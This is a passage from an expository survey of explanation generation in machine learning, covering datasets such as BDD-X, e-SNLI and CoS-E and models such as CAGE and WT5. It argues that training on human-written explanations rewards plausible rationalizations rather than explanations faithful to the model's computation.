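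In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to make the explanation module use the same parts of the scene as the driving module. Like Hendricks and colleagues, they distinguish introspective explanations from justifications, which they call rationalizations. In their view, rationalizations may help users accept a self-driving car but are less useful for understanding what causes its behavior.

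Kim and colleagues' dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 dashboard videos of about 40 seconds each, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. Annotators who knew US driving rules imagined they were driving instructors and wrote, in separate boxes, what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The annotators had no access to the drivers' thoughts, and the drivers were humans, not the neural network whose behavior the system would later explain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are therefore post-hoc rationalizations.

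Much of a typical reason can be predicted from the action alone. When two annotators described an action in identical words, the CIDEr score between their reasons was 201. A reason from a different video with the same action description still scored 137.

The network that drives, called the controller, receives the four latest video frames and measurements such as the car's speed. It divides the scene into 240 regions and computes

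$$y_t=\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}$$

where $x_{t,i}$ contains the features of region $i$ at time $t$, and the attention weights $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ add up to 1. From $y_t$ and its memory of earlier frames, the controller predicts the acceleration and the change of course. Kim and colleagues trained it to imitate human drivers, froze it, and then trained an LSTM to generate the descriptions and explanations.

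The explanation module always receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. With strong alignment, it also receives $y_t$ itself, so its information about the scene has passed through the controller's attention. With weak alignment, it computes its own weights $\alpha^j_{t,i}$, and training adds the penalty

$$\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

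This penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of weights are equal. It is large when the explanation module gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily. The version that generates rationalizations also computes its own weights but has no such penalty.

Kim and colleagues also varied $\lambda_c$, a setting that makes the controller concentrate its attention on fewer regions. They compared the generated reasons with the human ones using CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. For three of the versions, judges also rated explanations of 250 video intervals, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges said it was.

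| Version | $\lambda_c$ | CIDEr-D | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.24 | not rated |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.19 | not rated |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best aligned version scores 7.5 points higher than the rationalization version on CIDEr-D, but the comparison is not quite fair because the rationalization version used a controller without concentrated attention. When the aligned versions also lack it, weak alignment is ahead by 2.2 points and strong alignment by 0.25. Concentrated attention may help by giving the explanation module a clearer target, but showing this would require a rationalization version with $\lambda_c=100$. Concentrated attention also raised the controller's average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 meters per second squared. The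 human ratings differ little between versions, with 165 correct explanations for weak alignment, 160 for rationalization and 156 for strong alignment.

Both measures reward explanations that seem right to people watching the video, but neither tests whether an explanation is faithful. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe their result as an improvement in plausibility. Strong alignment ties explanations most closely to the controller, yet it received the lowest human rating. Kim and colleagues suspect that the controller attends to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could be, and that this confuses the explanation module. If they are right, a faithful explanation would sometimes mention an empty piece of roadside. Few annotators would write such an explanation, and most judges would probably reject it.

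One example supports alignment better than the averages do. The controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead, and the aligned versions generated explanations that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalization version gave that vehicle no weight and generated "because it's turning to the right." In this case, alignment made the explanation mention something that could have influenced the controller.

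This evidence shows only which regions could have influenced the controller. Kim and colleagues note that a region with a high weight may still have no effect on the output. Earlier work by Kim and Canny had filtered out such regions by checking their effect, which removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels, but Kim and colleagues did not apply the filter to BDD-X. If much of the controller's map consists of regions that make no difference, an explanation module can match the map closely and still mention things that did not affect the controller's output. Even a perfect match would show only where in the image the information comes from. The same region might contain a slow car, its brake lights and a crosswalk, and the module learns which of these to mention from the annotators' explanations.

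### Translating the moves of a game-playing agent

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain an agent's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior," and did not try to connect the explanation with the reasoning behind the agent's decision. Their agent plays Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping onto floating logs. Such an agent can learn by Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. An accurate explanation of a move might be that it had the highest estimated value, but this would tell most people very little.

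To find out what people say about their moves, Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 players thinking aloud during the game. The players matched their own remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. From these, the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any move, so that they would know which kind of sentence was right in each situation. They then trained a network of the kind used to translate between human languages. It takes a description of the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards, and produces a sentence.

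On three versions of the game board, the network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule for 69% to 80% of new moves, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. These results show that the network learned which sentence suits which situation, but they don't measure whether the sentences reflect an agent's reasons, because the correct sentences came from the grammar.

Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" of the agent, although they must give some insight into what it is doing. The network cannot guarantee accuracy because its input does not include the estimated values of the possible moves, so two agents that make the same move for different reasons get the same sentence. The system does not need an artificial agent, and in the user studies for *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar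 and colleagues, 2019), the moves came from human players.

The argument for this design is that people also invent plausible explanations of their own behavior, as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, and that we still accept these as some insight into their minds. But we do so partly because we know roughly how other people think, and can often guess what a person who gives a certain explanation will do next. We lack this knowledge of the agent. Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger partly because reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, do not learn to play it as people do. A remark that reveals something about a human player may therefore mislead someone who applies it to the agent.

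In the 2019 system, Ehsan and colleagues replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. The game paused after every move so players could say why they had made it. The researchers also switched from the word "rationalization" to "rationale," partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses. They still held that rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent decides.

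The new generator has two versions. One receives only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is all the agent needs to play well. The other receives the whole board. For the same move to the right, the narrow version's rationale is about cars to the left and in front, while the other's is that a central position leaves more time to react. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, write that they had expected the whole-board version to use information that the playing algorithm does not consider. That version can therefore give reasons the agent could not have had, and most participants preferred it.

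### Tying the explanation to the answer

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that the justifications from Park's model do not follow the system's actual processing. They also thought that checking a sentence against the picture, as the phrase-critic does for birds, was not enough, and that an explanation should refer to the objects that influenced the answer.

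Wu and Mooney's answering module divides the photograph into up to about 80 objects and weights them by attention. The explanation module receives the objects' weighted features, along with the question and the answer. This resembles Kim's strong alignment, although the explanation module applies further attention. Their choice of training sentences is more unusual. Human explanations in VQA-X give many different reasons, and Wu and Mooney wanted to train only on those that fit what the answering module had used.

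To select them, they used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients how much each part of an image contributes to an output. They applied it once to the score of the predicted answer and once to the probability that the explanation module assigns to a human explanation $y$. This gives two lists of contributions, one number per object in each, and the faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between them:

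$$S_f(y)=\cos\left(g(s_{\text{pred}}),\,g(\log p(y))\right)$$

Here $g$ stands for Grad-CAM and $s_{\text{pred}}$ for the score of the predicted answer. The result is 1 if the same objects contribute in the same proportions to the answer and to the sentence. If the answer "surfing" depended mainly on the surfer, an explanation whose probability depends mainly on the waves gets a low score, and the method leaves it out of training. Wu and Mooney set the threshold at 0.3 and dropped explanations for questions that the module had answered wrongly, which left about 15,000 of the 29,459 training examples. For the remaining sentences, they added the loss $1-S_f$, which pushes the two lists closer.

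They acknowledge that a score may be low because the human explanation does not fit the answering module's reasons, or because the explanation module has not yet learned to connect the sentence with the right objects.

Wu and Mooney then compared three versions, each trained on about 15,000 explanations. Besides the Grad-CAM score, they used LIME, which hides random sets of objects and fits a simple model of how hiding them changes the answer. The LIME score in the table measures how similar the two most influential objects are to the objects linked to words in the explanation.

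| Training explanations | Grad-CAM score | LIME score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.38 | 0.601 | 83.4 |
| Filtered | 0.45 | 0.651 | 85.1 |
| Filtered, with the added loss | 0.56 | 0.705 | 86.7 |

The rise in the Grad-CAM score is expected, since the filter and the added loss both target it. The LIME results are better evidence, because LIME measures how changes to the input affect the answer and was not used in training. The improvement was similar when Wu and Mooney considered the three most influential objects. But similar objects raise the score as well as identical ones, and even randomly selected explanations reached 0.60, so it is hard to say how good 0.705 is.

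Wu and Mooney also suggest that faithful training sentences help the model match human explanations. The last column supports this for training sets of equal size. However, a version trained on all the explanations without the filter scored 88.8, so filtering did no better than using more data. Most of the improvement over Park's model, which scored 71.3, came from other design changes.

"Faithful" here means that the answer and the explanation depend on similar objects in the picture. None of the earlier systems had a training objective that compared the influences on the answer with the influences on the sentence. But this requirement covers only part of what an explanation asserts. On average, the system linked 1.6 words per explanation to an object. In "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard," these might be "man" and "surfboard." The score does not measure whether the answering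 module used the fact that the man is riding the wave, or only the presence of a surfboard. Since Wu and Mooney froze the answering module before training the explanation module, the answer still does not depend on the explanation.

The closer connection did not lead to higher human ratings. In the benchmark by Kayser and colleagues, people rated how well explanations justified the models' correct answers. On VQA-X, Park's model scored 65.4 out of 100 and Wu and Mooney's scored 63.2, according to the figures Sammani and colleagues reproduce.

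Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, points out that Wu and Mooney's scores cover only the image and not the words of the question, and that the LIME score depends on details of their model. Ambsdorf extended the Grad-CAM idea to both image and text, used a different method for estimating contributions, and tested it on a newer model from the same benchmark. That model's explanation module receives the question and the predicted answer as well as the answering module's features, so it can produce a plausible sentence while largely ignoring those features. Ambsdorf removed the extra inputs step by step, expecting the answer and the explanation to depend on increasingly similar parts of the input. This happened for the text but not the image on a version of the NLI task with photographs as premises, and for neither on VQA-X.

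## Human-written explanations for text tasks and the models trained on them

Researchers had tens of thousands of human explanations to train models on for image tasks, and soon had hundreds of thousands for text tasks. e-SNLI (Camburu and colleagues, 2018) adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences.

### Collecting e-SNLI

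Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, and had to explain why the label was right. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The web page rejected sentences of fewer than three words and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

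In e-SNLI, an explanation for an entailment pair had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise, while one good reason was enough for a neutral or contradiction pair. The instructions also asked for self-contained sentences, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women." Each training pair received one explanation, and each validation or test pair received three.

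Many workers still took a shortcut. They wrote "Just because" followed by the whole premise, then "doesn't mean" and the whole hypothesis, which fits any neutral pair without explaining it. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the dataset for explanations within a few edits of one, and had workers replace the 11% that matched. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often gave only one of the several reasons that an entailment required. In other cases, the hypothesis nearly repeated part of the premise, which left little to explain.

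An error here means a failure to justify the gold label. By that standard e-SNLI is good, but its explanations, like those in VQA-X, justify a label rather than describe how a network chose it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of such datasets, accordingly defines its subject as text that explains "human decisions", meaning the labels. Even this definition does not fully fit e-SNLI, because its workers explained labels they had not chosen themselves.

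### Explanations from the hypothesis alone

A classifier can label about two thirds of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues tested whether a network could also write correct explanations from the hypothesis alone. They trained one network to write explanations and another, with the same encoder, to predict labels, giving both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right. The explanation network scored 6.83 points, where a fully correct explanation was worth one point. Camburu and colleagues concluded that relying on spurious correlations is about ten times harder for explanations than for labels.

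The factor of ten exaggerates the difference, because explanations are hard to get right even with the premise. Guessing gives the right label a third of the time and almost never gives a right sentence. It is fairer to ask how much each task loses without the premise. The joint model that Camburu and colleagues built sees both sentences, and on the same 100 pairs it produced 80 correct labels and roughly 28 points' worth of correct explanations. Removing the premise therefore cost about a sixth of the correct labels and three quarters of the correct explanations. (The generators differed in size and in how the researchers selected them, so this comparison is rough too.)

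A weaker conclusion still holds, that a correct explanation usually requires information from the premise. The label that accompanies it may not, since a joint model's classifier could still rely on the hypothesis alone.

### Explaining after the label and before it

The joint model, which Camburu and colleagues call e-InferSent, extends an existing NLI classifier, InferSent. An LSTM that reads in both directions turns the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$. The classifier receives

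$$f=[u,\;v,\;|u-v|,\;u\odot v]$$

where $|u-v|$ contains the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries and $u\odot v$ contains their products. A second LSTM receives the same $f$ and continues from the label, which is the gold label in training and the classifier's prediction in use. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

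The weight $\alpha$ is necessary because the explanation loss adds up over all the words of a sentence and would otherwise outweigh the label loss. Camburu and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.6$ and the size of the generator by label accuracy alone, since they wanted to generate explanations without reducing accuracy.

They also built two versions of a pipeline. In one, the network that writes the explanation uses attention over the words of the premise and hypothesis.

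| Model | Label accuracy | Inspected explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | none generated |
| Joint model | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Pipeline without attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Pipeline with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The researchers judged about 100 explanations per model themselves, because automatic scoring with BLEU barely distinguished the generated explanations from human ones. The joint model's percentage covers only the 80 pairs it labeled correctly.

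Camburu and colleagues concluded from the joint model's result that a classifier can gain justifications without losing accuracy. That is right, but one would also expect unchanged accuracy if the generator had simply learned to write sentences alongside a classifier that worked as before. The pipeline lost about two points of accuracy and gave much better explanations. Part of that improvement comes from attention, and part may come from model selection, since the researchers chose the pipeline's generators for how well they predicted human explanations.

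The pipeline works only because explanations in e-SNLI reveal their labels. A classifier given only the human explanation predicted the gold label 96.83% of the time. An explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park." But the workers usually phrased their explanations in a way that fits one label. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that even after the filtering, most e-SNLI explanations follow one of 28 patterns, each tied to a label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Camburu's team compiled these patterns for later work in which they searched for contradictory explanations from such a model. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not consider the patterns a defect, since "X is another form of Y" is often what a reader needs to know.

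The patterns matter for the pipeline, however, because once the first network generates "does not mean", the label is in effect already "neutral", whatever the surrounding words. Camburu and colleagues wrote that the design gives more confidence that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. The second network does depend on the text, but it could be using the phrasing rather than the reason, so a separate test is needed to tell whether explaining first makes an explanation faithful.

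An example from Camburu and colleagues shows how easily people assume that a model's explanation reveals what caused its prediction. The premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture, and the gold label is entailment. The joint model predicted "neutral" and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues attributed the wrong label to the network leaving out the words "facing the camera". But the generator wrote the explanation after it had received "neutral", and mentioning the camera would have weakened the case for that label. It could therefore have left out the camera whether or not the classifier had ignored it.

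The mismatch between the joint model's labels and explanations was clearer on unfamiliar text. Without further training, the model correctly labeled 57% of pairs in MultiNLI, a dataset with many kinds of written and spoken English. Among the correctly labeled pairs that the researchers inspected, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The classifier could evidently label a MultiNLI pair correctly even when the generator produced no valid explanation. On SICK-E, whose sentences are more like those in SNLI, accuracy was slightly lower, at 54%, but 30.64% of the explanations were correct.

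### Commonsense questions: CoS-E and CAGE

NLI has three fixed labels, so a phrase like "does not mean" can reveal the answer. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) worked with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset in which each question has its own answers. They collected an explanation for each question in its training and development sets and called the result Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

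As in e-SNLI, workers highlighted text and then wrote an explanation, but they had fewer rules to follow. Their instructions asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although they saw the gold answer, as in e-SNLI, and not a prediction. In version 1.0 of the dataset, 58% of the explanations contain that answer. In other cases workers ruled out the wrong choices, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people to reason about.

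The main purpose of CoS-E was to help a model answer questions. For their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), Rajani and colleagues further trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write explanations and trained BERT, a Google language model, to choose an answer. BERT receives the question, the explanation and the answer choices, whereas the second network in the e-SNLI pipeline receives only the explanation.

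Rajani and colleagues trained GPT to generate explanations in two ways. In the "reasoning" variant, GPT receives the question and the choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and can produce an explanation before an answer is chosen. In the "rationalization" variant, it receives the question, the choices, an answer and the word "because". The researchers wrote that rationalizations cannot count as commonsense reasoning but make a model more accessible.

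They measured BERT's accuracy on the development set with different kinds of added text:

| Text added to the question | Used in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.8% |
| Human explanation | training only | 65.5% |
| CAGE explanation (reasoning) | training and testing | 72.6% |
| Words the worker highlighted | training and testing | 70.0% |
| Human explanation | training and testing | 89.8% |
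| Human explanation, question removed | training and testing | 84.5% |

The last three rows are not fair tests of question answering, as the researchers acknowledge, because the workers who wrote the explanations and did the highlighting knew the answers. The third row is a fair test, and its gain of almost nine points is large. On the test set, CAGE reached 64.7%, ten points more than the best earlier model. The rationalization variant beat that earlier model by six points.

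The explanations had some influence on BERT's answers, even though BERT also had the question. When the researchers replaced the explanations for 50 examples with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. In the joint e-SNLI model, the generated explanation cannot influence the label, because the label is fixed before the explanation begins.

The wording of a generated explanation gives little indication of whether it came before or after the answer. According to Rajani and colleagues, the reasoning variant, which explains before answering, and the rationalization variant, which explains afterward, often produced the same sentence, or sentences that differed only in word order or in the answer they mentioned. For a question about where a hiker put his food, the reasoning variant produced "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" and the rationalization variant produced "a backpack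 is used to carry food and supplies". People who saw only the explanation guessed the model's answer 42% of the time with either variant.

The gain did not carry over to CommonsenseQA version 1.11, which came out shortly before the paper's final version and had five choices per question instead of three. On that version, CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT without explanations scored 56.7%. Rajani and colleagues found nothing obviously wrong with the generated explanations, many of which contained the right answer even when BERT chose another. For a question about where one could store spare linens near one's socks, the system generated "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers". A reader who took that explanation as the system's reason would have expected a different answer.

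The human explanations for version 1.11 also had a serious flaw. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) reports that 20% of them belong to a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. Wiegreffe and Marasović found 529 copies of "Rivers flow trough valleys", with the spelling mistake, probably all from a single annotator. They also found 134 copies of "health complications" and 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant". The flaw may have contributed to CAGE's poor result, but it cannot explain why BERT ignored explanations that named the right answer. Researchers later collected a replacement, ECQA, for the same questions. According to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), its explanations summarize what annotators wrote about every answer choice, not only the right one, and people prefer them to those in CoS-E.

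### One model for label and reason

By 2020 a single pretrained network could do the work of both modules. T5, a language model from Google, treats every task as turning one text into another, so it outputs the label as an ordinary word. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), short for "Why, T5?", used this format to train T5 to output explanations along with labels, without changing its architecture or loss. The training data had the word "explain" in front of the input and the explanation added to the target output. If the input begins with "explain sentiment:" and the review complains about terrible acting, the target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is just "negative".

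This design lets developers mix examples that have explanations with examples that don't. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labeled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, slightly more than the best earlier model. Raters approved of its explanations more often than of the human ones. On CoS-E, it answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, a percentage point below the best earlier model.

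WT5 hardly needed the large datasets to learn to write free-text explanations. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels in the training data but only 100 of the explanations. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor the quality of the explanations changed noticeably. On e-SNLI, accuracy stayed about the same, and the explanations still resembled the human ones more than those of the best earlier system did. Extractive rationales were much harder to learn from few examples. A hundred explanations are enough to show a pretrained model what an explanation in e-SNLI looks like, but they seem far too few to teach it to report on its own processing, even if they contained any information about that.

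The model could also explain answers on a task for which it had seen no explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on CoS-E with answers only. After they made the two input formats more similar, it explained most of its CoS-E answers. When asked which rubber toy filled with helium makes a child happy, it answered "balloon" and explained, "balloon is a toy filled with helium." When asked where to obtain a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and explained, "A bass fiddle is an instrument." Both explanations are true and relevant, and a person could write either after being told the answer.

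WT5 writes the label before the explanation, so the label cannot depend on the explanation. In their introduction, Narang and colleagues compare the model to people, who also cannot observe how they reach a judgment but are still asked for their reasons. In their conclusion, they concede that the method improves interpretability only on the surface and that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

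Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, had earlier reversed this order for algebra problems, and contrasted their method with systems that give plausible descriptions after the fact. Their dataset has about 100,000 multiple-choice problems with worked solutions, taken from practice material for exams such as the GMAT and from crowd workers. The model writes a solution and then picks one of five options. It does this by generating a program with 22 kinds of operations, some of which output a word while others calculate. To find the number of ways to draw two cards from a pack of 52, for instance, the program takes both numbers, computes 1,326, stores the result and prints it in the solution. Another operation looks up a calculated result among the options and returns its letter. The model chose correctly for 36.4% of the test problems, while ordinary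 text generators trained on the same solutions stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. Most of its successes needed only one or two steps, such as "120 / 10 = 12 cakes. Answer is C." When the letter comes from such a lookup, the printed calculation helped produce the answer. This is true of the arithmetic but not of the surrounding words, and it depends on the task having steps that a computer can execute, which an explanation such as "Child does not imply daughter" lacks.

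### What other datasets have in common

Wiegreffe and Marasović found 65 datasets of textual explanations, most of them a year or two old at the time. They divided the explanations into marked passages, free text, and structured explanations, which follow a fixed form such as a chain of facts. Researchers use the datasets to improve accuracy on a task, train models to explain, and check whether a model's explanations resemble people's. None of these uses requires the human explanation to match how a model reached its answer.

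There is also evidence that the words people mark as reasons differ from those that classifiers rely on. The survey cites work by Carton and colleagues, who found that the marked words were not always enough to produce a highly accurate classifier's prediction, and that the remaining words sometimes supported the same prediction. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, the mismatch is partly due to the dataset's design, because workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and highlighting those words cannot show that something is missing from the premise. But a network trained on human reasons still learns what people consider important, which is not always what determines a classifier's prediction.

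Human-written explanations can be unreliable even before a model is trained on them. Most projects ask annotators to explain a label that someone else assigned and assume that they agree with it. People often disagree about NLI labels, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an unsure annotator's explanation may be no better than a guess. They recommend that the same person supply both the label and the explanation, or at least say whether the label seems right. They add that for some tasks, such as detecting deception or predicting whether an offender will reoffend, people may be unable to give good explanations even after training. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's study, in which passersby could not say why they preferred one pair of stockings. On such tasks, people's explanations may misdescribe their own judgments.

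Reusing text to save money caused further errors. The premises in SNLI were captions of photographs, so e-SNLI-VE replaced each premise with its photograph and kept the hypothesis, label and explanation. But the people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photographs. If a caption doesn't say whether a woman is outdoors but the photograph shows whether she is, the label "neutral" and its explanation are wrong. e-SNLI-VE corrected the neutral pairs in its validation and test sets, but not those in its training set.

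Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having other workers edit the explanations in a second round. They also cite VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes and other images, as a model of careful collection. Its annotators had to pass an exam, and the lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours. Measures like these improve the justifications without changing what they are about.

### Present uses

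Few text datasets come with explanations, so researchers still use the older ones to train models that must explain their answers on other datasets. Yang, Glockner and colleagues tested how well this works in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2025). They trained about 700 versions of two models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to output a label followed by an explanation. The training data came from either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They tested the models on 19 other datasets covering NLI, fact-checking and detecting false statements in machine-written summaries.

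As with WT5, training on more examples helped little. T5 received an average human rating of 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1 when trained on 64 examples per label from e-SNLI, with poor explanations removed, and 0.678 when trained on all of e-SNLI. The choice of dataset mattered more. Models trained on e-FEVER usually predicted labels better but explained them worse than models trained on e-SNLI. More data could even do harm, since OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI was rated 0.408, the lowest of the 13 models that people judged.

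Yang and colleagues also report that models with more accurate labels tend to give better explanations. To compare so many models, they used a network trained on human judgments to estimate whether an explanation is acceptable for a given pair and label. They always gave this network the gold label, so an explanation that supports a wrong prediction will tend to score badly even if it describes the model's mistake exactly. Some of the connection between accuracy and explanation quality therefore comes from the scoring method. The human raters saw only correctly predicted examples, again with the gold label, and judged whether the explanation justified that label. This closely follows the original purpose of e-SNLI but leaves out the cases in which a user would most want to know how the model reached its answer.

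Human explanations also serve as examples in the prompts of large language models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares them in this role with explanations written by the prompted models and by other models.

Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, argues that e-SNLI cannot serve as a reliable benchmark because researchers have to check a sample of 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Abzianidze proposes replacing the free text with proofs from LangPro, a program that solves NLI problems using formal logic, and estimates that it could supply proofs for at least 20,000 existing problems. A computer can compare these proofs automatically, and each one records the steps by which LangPro reached its answer. If a neural network were trained to reproduce the proofs, however, they would still show LangPro's reasoning rather than the network's.

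## What the training objective rewards

A network trained on e-SNLI learns to output the annotators' reasons, just as one trained to reproduce LangPro's proofs would learn to output LangPro's reasons. This follows from the loss of Camburu and colleagues' joint model, $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$.

For a training pair $x$ with gold label $y^*$ and a human explanation consisting of the words $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the two terms are

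$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log p(y^*\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(e_t\mid e_{1:t-1},y^*,x)$$

The first term of the loss is small if the classifier gives the gold label a high probability. The second is small if the generator gives a high probability to each word of the annotator's explanation. Neither term measures whether the generated explanation matches the classifier's computation.

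For a given pair and label, the average explanation loss over everything people might write is

$$H(p_{\text{human}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p)$$

where $p_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of human explanations and $p$ is the generator's distribution. The entropy $H$ measures how much people's sentences vary, and training cannot reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the generator writes exactly as people do. The ideal generator is therefore the same for every classifier, however the classifier works.

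The generator also gets no practice at explaining the classifier's mistakes, since it always receives the gold label during training.

The argument also applies to WT5, which Narang and colleagues trained with the usual text-generation loss. WT5 generates the explanation after the label, so training does reward explanations that fit the label. But many sentences fit a label without describing what caused the model to choose it.

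### A classifier that reacts to one word

In SNLI, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. Imagine a classifier that gives "contradiction" a probability of 95% whenever the hypothesis contains this word, without using the premise. Its input is the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." As an explanation, an annotator has written, "A man cannot play a guitar and sleep at the same time."

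The label loss is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05. If the generator gives each of the annotator's 12 words a probability of 0.5, the explanation loss is about 8.3. That is a low estimate, because Camburu and colleagues' joint model had a perplexity of 10.58, or a typical probability of about 0.09 per word, which gives a loss of about 28 for 12 words.

A second classifier might compare playing a guitar with sleeping and also arrive at 95%. Both losses would stay the same, and so would the explanation, which is true of the scene in either case. The explanation correctly describes how the second classifier reaches its answer, but not how the first does. It implies that the answer would change if the premise described the man lying in bed with his eyes closed, whereas the first classifier would still answer "contradiction".

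A faithful explanation of the first classifier would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." Annotators do not write such sentences. If a generator gave this one a high probability, it would give less to the annotator's explanation, and its loss would rise. The objective therefore penalizes a faithful explanation when a classifier's method differs from human reasoning.

The label loss does discourage the shortcut on other pairs. If the premise is "A baby is asleep in a crib" and the hypothesis is "The baby is sleeping", the gold label is "entailment". A classifier that gives this label a probability of 2.5% has a loss of 3.7. With enough such pairs, training will weaken the shortcut. But the loss penalizes wrong labels, so a shortcut that rarely produces one receives little penalty. The shortcuts most likely to survive training are therefore those that cause few errors, and these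 shortcuts are also hard for a developer to notice.

### What the argument leaves open

Training does not reward faithfulness, but a model can have properties that its training did not reward. In the joint model, the classifier and the generator receive the same features from one encoder, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce both losses. To generate a sentence about a guitar, the generator needs features that contain information about the guitar. The classifier receives those features too, and using them would reduce the label loss on pairs where "sleeping" is misleading. Learning to explain could therefore lead the classifier to compare the two sentences instead of relying on a shortcut. But the classifier could also give the guitar almost no weight, so that only the generator makes use of that information. Researchers later tested which of these happens by changing the input and observing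 whether the label and the explanation changed together.

A model that reasons much as people do would give faithful explanations even without being rewarded for faithfulness, because the reasons people give would also describe how it reached its answers. The lack of such a reward matters most for models that reason differently from people. The explanations do not show which kind of model produced them, since training rewards the same sentences in both.

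### Warnings at the time

In 2020, Narang and colleagues conceded that WT5 might make up its explanations. They also noticed that the model's explanations resembled the reference explanations more closely than their own handwritten ones did. They wrote that the model had more likely learned some of the spurious characteristics of the explanations in each dataset than produced better explanations. One would expect this from a loss that rewards imitation.

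Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined how readers interpret explanations. Drawing on social science, they distinguished causal attribution, which identifies what led to a behavior, from social attribution, which credits someone with beliefs and goals. People also make social attributions to machines. If a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are male, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. An explanation can likewise lead readers to credit a model with an intention it does not have.

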